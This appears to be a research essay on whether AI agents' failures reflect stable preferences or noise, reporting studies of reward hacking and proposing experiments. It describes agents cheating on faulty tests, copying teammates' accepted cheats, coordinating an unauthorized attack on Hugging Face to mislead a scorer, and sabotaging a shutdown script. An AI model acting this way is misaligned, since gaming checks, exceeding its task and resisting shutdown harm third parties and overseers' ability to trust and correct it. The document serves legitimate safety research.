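A small change in the prompt can greatly affect how often a model cheats. On one task designed to elicit cheating, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

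Such sensitivity can make predictable behavior look like variance. If a model always cheats without that line and never cheats with it, anyone who knows the rule can predict every run. But if researchers include the line in half of their prompts and pool the results, variance will make up half of the measured error. The error study likewise pooled exam attempts with different example questions.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

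Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how much the same model's cheating can vary with what it sees. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

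The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the 17 experiments. In the last column, cheating counts as the error, and the cheating rate is assumed to be the same on every problem.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated | Variance share |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% | 93% |
| The problem and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% | 56% |
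| Teammates' honest work | 4% | 96% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% | 66% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 6% |

The model had the same parameters in every row. Its failures were mostly variance when it worked alone and almost entirely bias after it saw a cheat that had been accepted, so the variance share can depend more on the situation than on the model.

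When agents could see a cheat that had been accepted, they cheated in nearly every run, and the result was always a pass on the faulty test. Their methods still varied. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of copying the example. The failures would therefore look much more consistent in a comparison of results than in a comparison of code.

Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. Adding one sentence about how acceptance worked raised cheating from 6% to 44%, and adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered it from 96% to 68%. These results suggest that agents consistently aim to get their work accepted, and that their behavior varies because it depends on what they believe will be accepted.

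But that can't be the whole explanation, because a third of the agents imitated a cheat that the reviewer had just rejected. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to do so. Vaid's other explanation is that a teammate's code supplies a working method, and language models readily adopt methods they see in their prompt. Adopting a method for that reason is closer to imitation than to pursuit of a goal.

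Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So the pressure to pass doesn't affect every model in the same way. But Opus 5.5 is not honest in every setting, as it cheated in about 30% of runs on peralice's benchmark.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined their messages and written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

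Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they shared the objective of getting a passing score anyway. Groups of agents worked on different ways to mislead the automated scorer, and the attack grew out of this work. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how the scorer worked and that stealing the answers was secondary.

The agents' methods were varied and often unsuccessful, but their aim was very consistent. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but said they joined because the results would help the board's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers.

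That 90% overstates how common the aim was among all the agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were only a few percent of them. Scoring every run by whether the agent joined the attack would attribute well over 90% of the error to variance, even though the attackers coordinated and shared a purpose.

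The incident is weaker evidence that such a failure repeats. The agents read one another's messages, so their 700 decisions to join were not independent. The incident shows that one group of agents developed a common aim, but not how often other groups would do the same.

In another case, agents with the same chance to cheat did not share a single aim. According to tbreak, a technology site, a method of fooling the automatic grader spread through a swarm of 100 Google DeepMind agents that were writing mathematical proofs. Some agents exploited it from the start and others took it up later, but about 24% acted as whistleblowers, for example by warning their peers or filing complaints.

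### A preference or a reward

The Hugging Face agents were pursuing a score, not an outcome like those in the preference study, such as less poverty or a free kayak. Neither Vaid nor METR measured the agents' preferences among such outcomes, so their results provide no evidence that a ranking of them caused the cheating. The best example of errors that do follow a model's ranking comes from short tasks. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, models shifted their estimates toward the number that would benefit a good cause.

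Reward is the more likely source, because training rewards models for passing automated checks. An agent that has learned to value passing will try to pass even when the task is broken. In the error study's terms, this is Bias(spec) if training rewarded cheating, and Bias(mesa) if training penalized cheating but the model cheats anyway. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because companies rarely publish their training objectives in enough detail.

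The distinction between reward and preference may also fade during training. The Hugging Face agents found a cheat within hours but didn't rely on it because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. The agents kept working for days to satisfy a rule that existed only in their reasoning. A goal that guides so much planning without any reward works much like a preference. Faisal also reports Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

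Some of the agents risked their own scores by volunteering for experiments that could ruin their tasks but would give the others useful information. This apparent loyalty to the group is less striking because the agents recruiting them often looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose.

### Goal drift during a run

An agent can also start a run with one aim and end it with another, which researchers call goal drift. This seems to have happened to the Hugging Face agents. In the first hours, most messages on the board were about valid solutions to the tasks. Two days later, most were about ways to mislead the scorer, and by the following afternoon about 60% related to the attack.

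Much of this was a change of method. The agents were trying to get a passing score throughout, and turned to cheating when honest work failed. Activity around the attack dropped after it produced little that helped with the scorer, although many of the runs had also ended by then. The agents were probably still pursuing a passing score on the last day, but someone who saw only that day might conclude that they had acquired a new goal of breaking into computers.

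Vaid tested whether an agent that had seen a cheat would also cheat on a new problem with nothing in the record to copy. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the effect seems to have come mostly from the conversation itself. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

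This kind of drift could make runs differ from one another even though each is internally consistent. For example, two copies of a model might start the same job with the same goal, but one might happen to open a file containing an accepted cheat and, because of that, cheat for the rest of the job.

Longer runs offer more chances for this to happen. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance per hour of coming across such a file and always cheats afterward. After one hour, 5% of runs involve cheating, and after ten hours, 40% do. The variance grows from about 0.05 to 0.24, but its share of the error falls from 95% to 60% because cheating becomes more common. Goal drift can therefore explain why long runs end in more varied ways, but in this simple form, like simple compounding, it predicts the opposite of the error study's finding on length.

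## Observations that would decide between the explanations

Each explanation for why models with consistent preferences fail in varied ways predicts different experimental results. More than one could be partly right, so the table shows what each predicts if it is the main explanation. "Strict tests" are tests like the preference ladders, which make an outcome better or worse in small steps.

| Observation | Preference tests overstate consistency | The measures describe different things | Deviations build up over long runs | Stated preferences do not govern action | Failures serve a consistent aim |
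|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility fit deeper into a run | Steady, but strict-test scores are low throughout | Steady | Falls if early mistakes cause later ones, otherwise steady | Steady | Steady |
| Link between consistent preferences and consistent failures at equal capability | Appears only with strict tests | None | Positive | None | No prediction |
| Amount of variance as models grow, at fixed difficulty and length | No prediction | Falls, even where its share rises | Falls, but is higher on longer tasks at every size | No prediction | Falls, leaving a bias toward the aim |
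| Mistakes that favor the higher-ranked outcome | About half | No prediction | About half | About half | More than half, if the ranking is the aim |
| Long-task variance after training for consistent choices | Falls | Unchanged | Falls if single steps become less noisy | Unchanged | No prediction |
| Average of many runs | Follows the ranking loosely | No prediction | Follows the ranking | Departs from the ranking | Follows the aim, which may be a high score |

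The view that the measures describe different things is the hardest to refute, because it does not predict the direction in which a model's mistakes tend to fall. It gains support mainly when the other explanations' predictions fail.

### Preferences in the middle of a long run

Researchers could give an agent a long job, such as a software repair, and save the whole conversation after 0, 50, 100 and 200 actions. They would start many copies from each saved point, ask each copy to choose between two outcomes, and then discard it so that the questions could not affect the run or one another. The outcomes, the wording and the number of replies would be the same at every saved point. With 50 outcomes and 20 replies per pair, each saved point would need 24,500 replies.

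The utility fit should fall if early mistakes make later ones more likely, as they did for models adding up running totals without reasoning. If errors simply accumulate, a choice at action 200 is as reliable as one at the start, and the fit stays level. A falling fit would therefore support only the first version of the view that deviations build up.

Comparing scores fitted to each run with scores fitted to all the runs together would also help. Suppose that by action 200, the model consistently ranks a kayak above a coffee mug in half of the runs and below it in the other half. Scores fitted to a single run would predict the choices in that run well, while the pooled scores would do no better than chance on that pair. This would suggest that the model drifts toward different aims in different runs, whereas ordinary noise would make both sets of scores fit worse.

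In the preference study, scores barely changed when unrelated software engineering text came before the questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested context that was relevant to the choices. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The categories of outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, but rankings within them changed considerably. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

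An experiment on depth therefore has to keep the job the same throughout, or a change of context could look like decay.

Other researchers have measured depth, but for goals they assigned. *Technical Report* (2025) studied goal drift over more than 100,000 tokens and found that agents became more prone to copying patterns in their context as it grew. The newer agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) kept maximizing a fictional hedge fund's profits under pressure to do otherwise. But when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted too.

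*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift leveled off instead of continuing to grow in its rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. This is a good reason to test several depths, since a fit that drops early and then holds steady has different implications from one that keeps falling.

### Both measures on the same models

As of December 2026, no known study had measured both preference coherence and error incoherence in the same models. Graham and colleagues came closest, reanalyzing the answers from the error study and testing newer models for contradictions, but they did not fit utilities to any model's choices.

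Such a study would have to hold capability constant, because capability is related to both measures. In the preference study, utility fit correlated with MMLU scores at 0.76. If error incoherence correlated with the same scores at 0.6, the two measures would correlate at about 0.46 (0.76 × 0.6) even if nothing else connected them.

Researchers could compare models with similar capability scores or control for capability statistically. At the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.5, and about 86 for a correlation of 0.3. The real numbers would be higher because models from the same developer tend to resemble one another.

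*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) provides a parallel from forecasting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit against someone whose probabilities are inconsistent. Across 15 models forecasting stocks, the models less open to such bets tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence may improve forecasts, but greater capability could also produce both coherence and accuracy.

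Recent models also differ too little on the standard preference test to decide between the explanations. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the average utility fit of the seven models ranged only from 93.4% to 95.6%. Scores on the preference ladders vary much more, so they would be more useful.

Researchers should also separate noise from lasting contradictions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) does this for probabilities by asking the same questions in three wordings. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of clouds, a 60% chance of rain if it is cloudy and no chance of rain otherwise. Its overall estimate for rain should then be 30%. If its answer is above 30% in some wordings and below in others, the mismatch is mostly noise. If the answer is about 40% in all three, the model's beliefs contradict one another. The same method would work for preference cycles.

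If models with more consistent preferences also failed more consistently, that would support the view that noise in single choices builds up over long runs. If a study with enough statistical power to detect this link found none, the result would fit equally well with the view that the measures describe different things and the view that stated preferences do not govern action.

### Size at fixed difficulty and length

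To isolate the effect of model size, researchers would need models of different sizes with the same training data and assistant training, and a task whose length they can set. The running-total task would work well, because a list of 200 additions has more steps than a list of 50, but the steps are no harder. Each model would add up each list 30 times, and the researchers would record how far each total was from the right answer.

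Studies of these failures should report the amounts of squared bias and variance as well as their shares of the error, because variance can fall while its share rises. If that happened as models grew, it would favor the view that the measures describe different things. If the amount of variance rose with model size, larger models would be more erratic on the task, and the choice of measure could not explain the result.

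If deviations build up, the variance should also be higher on longer lists at every model size.

"Fixed difficulty" can mean the same tasks or the same success rate, because larger models find the same tasks easier. A second comparison could fix the success rate by giving larger models harder pass-or-fail tasks, so that every model succeeds half the time. Total error would then be equal across models, so a larger share of error from variance would also mean a larger amount of variance.

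Hägele and colleagues plotted bias and variance separately for the Qwen3 models, but they did not fix how long each model reasoned. Reporting bias and variance as separate amounts would also avoid some odd results. Graham and colleagues used the error study's code to score invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options. A set with four right answers and the wrong answers split three and two scored 0.997 for error incoherence. An even split scored 0.940, so pure guessing looked slightly more coherent than a weak tendency to be right.

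### Whether mistakes favor preferred outcomes

Researchers could have an agent spend hundreds of steps sending medical supplies to destinations named in its instructions. Each step could include two wrong destinations that are equally easy to pick by mistake, one of which leads to an outcome the model ranked higher. Swapping the two outcomes in half of the runs would cancel out any habit of picking a particular name. The researchers would then count how many wrong deliveries favored the higher-ranked outcome.

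If the agent's slips are aimless, they should split about evenly between the higher-ranked and lower-ranked outcomes. If more of them lead to the higher-ranked outcome, that would be strong evidence that the ranking affects the agent's actions, even when it has instructions to do something else. The agent might instead be aiming for a high score, so a second version of the test should award more points for the lower-ranked outcome.

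A small lean would be easy to miss. Suppose the true rate is 55% instead of 50%. The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of finding a lean where none exists, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The corresponding values from the bell curve are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of mistakes needed is

n = [ (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.5) ]² ≈ 780

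A lean of 60% would take only about 190 mistakes to detect, while a lean of 52% would take about 4,900.

These are numbers of mistakes, so if an agent goes wrong in 4% of its runs, collecting 780 would take about 19,500 runs. Counting several mistakes from one run would require fewer runs, but one misunderstanding can cause all of them, so they are not independent. The safest approach is to count only the first mistake in each run.

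The model must also prefer one outcome to the other. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and others on choices between saving people of different nationalities. When GPT-4o could give a neutral answer, it did so in every comparison. Researchers should therefore offer a neutral option when they first rank the outcomes, and use only pairs for which the model still chooses one outcome.

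Unclear instructions can also make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. In other research that Graham and colleagues describe, models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. The sabotage largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

The writing competition in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also changed only the outcome attached to a task. But an essay can only be better or worse, so the competition could not show which of two outcomes a mistake favored. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) has 4,335 branching tasks, each with a reference solution for each side of a conflict between two values. The values agents showed in these tasks could differ from those the same models chose in multiple-choice questions. However, the agents were choosing between conflicting values,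 not departing from a clear instruction.

### Training for consistent choices

The best way to test whether consistent preferences affect a model's behavior on long tasks is to make its preferences more consistent and see what else changes. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three penalties that developers could use for this, none of which requires right answers or specifies what a model should want.

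The simplest penalty applies to probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. Someone could sell it two bets at those odds for 30 cents each, one paying 50 cents if it rains and the other paying 50 cents if it doesn't. The seller would collect 60 cents and pay out 50 cents whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total possible payouts, which here is 0.1.

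Another penalty measures contradictions between purchases. Suppose a model buys basket A for $10 when basket B costs $9. After prices change, it buys B for $10 when A costs $8. Each time, the model passed up a cheaper basket, so the two purchases imply opposite preferences. The penalty is the fraction by which the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradiction. Here a 10% cut is enough, because the first budget falls to $9 and B no longer costs less than that, so the penalty is 0.1.

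Andrews's last penalty covers investments that pay out in different circumstances, and tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could explain all the choices. Each penalty is based on a theorem that choices meeting certain conditions always fit some consistent set of beliefs or preferences. A score of zero therefore means that no other test of the same answers could reveal an inconsistency of that kind. For the shopping penalty, this holds only if prices are drawn at random, which rules out exact ties.

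A researcher could train one copy of a model with the shopping penalty and another on the same problems without it. A third copy could learn to give the same answers to reworded factual questions. Each copy would then attempt the same long tasks 30 times. If variance fell only in the first copy, consistent preferences would probably be the cause. If it fell equally in the first and third, a general reduction in noise would be the likelier cause. If it did not change in any copy, that would suggest that consistency in short answers does not carry over to long tasks.

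Andrews does not report a training run. Some evidence suggests that training can make models more coherent, including studies Andrews cites in which it made their probabilities more consistent. But simple shopping problems may leave little to improve. In another study Andrews cites, GPT-3.5's average consistency score was above 0.997 out of 1 when it divided a budget between two goods. Training would need more goods and more budgets, as well as a check for trivial solutions, because a model that always spent everything on apples would receive no penalty.

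Narrow training can also make a model less consistent. When Graham and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 replies. This version also scored 16 percentage points lower than the original on a math test, and such a loss of ability could by itself change the variance on long tasks. In a few trials with models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency, so the same precaution would make sense here.

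### The average of many runs

If long runs are noisy attempts to follow a stable ranking, averaging enough of them should cancel the noise. Researchers could ask an agent to plan a charity's spending for a year without telling it which causes to favor, repeat the job hundreds of times, and compare the average spending on each cause with the model's earlier ranking of the causes.

Averaging many runs can reveal a preference that no single run would show. Suppose a model splits money between two causes and gives its preferred one 52% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. One run would be almost no evidence of the preference, but the average of 400 runs has a standard error of only 0.5 points, so the 2-point difference from an even split would be easy to detect.

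If the agent's average spending across runs followed its stated ranking of causes, that would support the view that long runs add noise to a stable preference. A stable average that departed from the ranking would suggest that the stated preferences did not determine the spending. To check whether the agent was instead aiming for a high score, researchers could award points for spending on a low-ranked cause and see whether average spending shifted toward it.

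The causes have to cost the same, or the researchers have to swap the costs between them. Otherwise, a model might spend more on shelters than on malaria just because shelters cost more. The researchers also need to look at individual runs. If a model gave everything to malaria in half of the runs and everything to shelters in the other half, the average would be an even split that occurred in no run.

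Averaging does not remove every departure from a preference. Abels and colleagues used a statistical model of choice that separates what an AI system values from how it picks an action. The model allows for random lapses and imprecise choices, which would make average spending more even across causes without changing their order. It also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last action, which can push every run in the same direction and so could survive averaging and look like preferences.

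In one study, researchers repeated 100 scenarios from each game ten times and ran another 400 once to estimate the noise. The preferences they inferred from short tests still did not reliably predict play in the games, which is evidence against the idea that noise alone hides the stated ranking. But the games had at most five rounds, so the question remains open for long tasks.

### Confounds

The order of the options could distort the test inside long runs. If a model increasingly picked the first option as a run went on, averaging over both orders would make it look indifferent. Researchers should report each order separately or estimate the position effect alongside the preferences, as *AI Revealed Preferences* does.

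Models refuse more often when a request involves something they rank low, so dropping the runs with refusals leaves a biased sample. It is better to count refusals as a separate result. In the contradiction test by Graham and colleagues, a model that refused every time counted as consistent.

**Awareness of being tested** can change what a model does. *AI Revealed Preferences* argues that this was a limited problem in its experiments, because the models had to do the tasks they chose and no choice was obviously right. That argument would not apply to the delivery test, where following the instructions is obviously right and a model that suspects a test may take extra care. Researchers could tell the agent in a random half of the runs that it was being tested, and compare the results with those from the other half.

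Long runs are hard to compare with short ones when the model chooses how long to reason. If easy repairs finish after 60 actions, only the difficult ones supply data at action 200. Utility fit could then appear to worsen later in a run because the later measurements come from runs that were already going badly. Using tasks with a fixed number of steps would avoid this problem, as would comparing early and late points only within runs that reached both.
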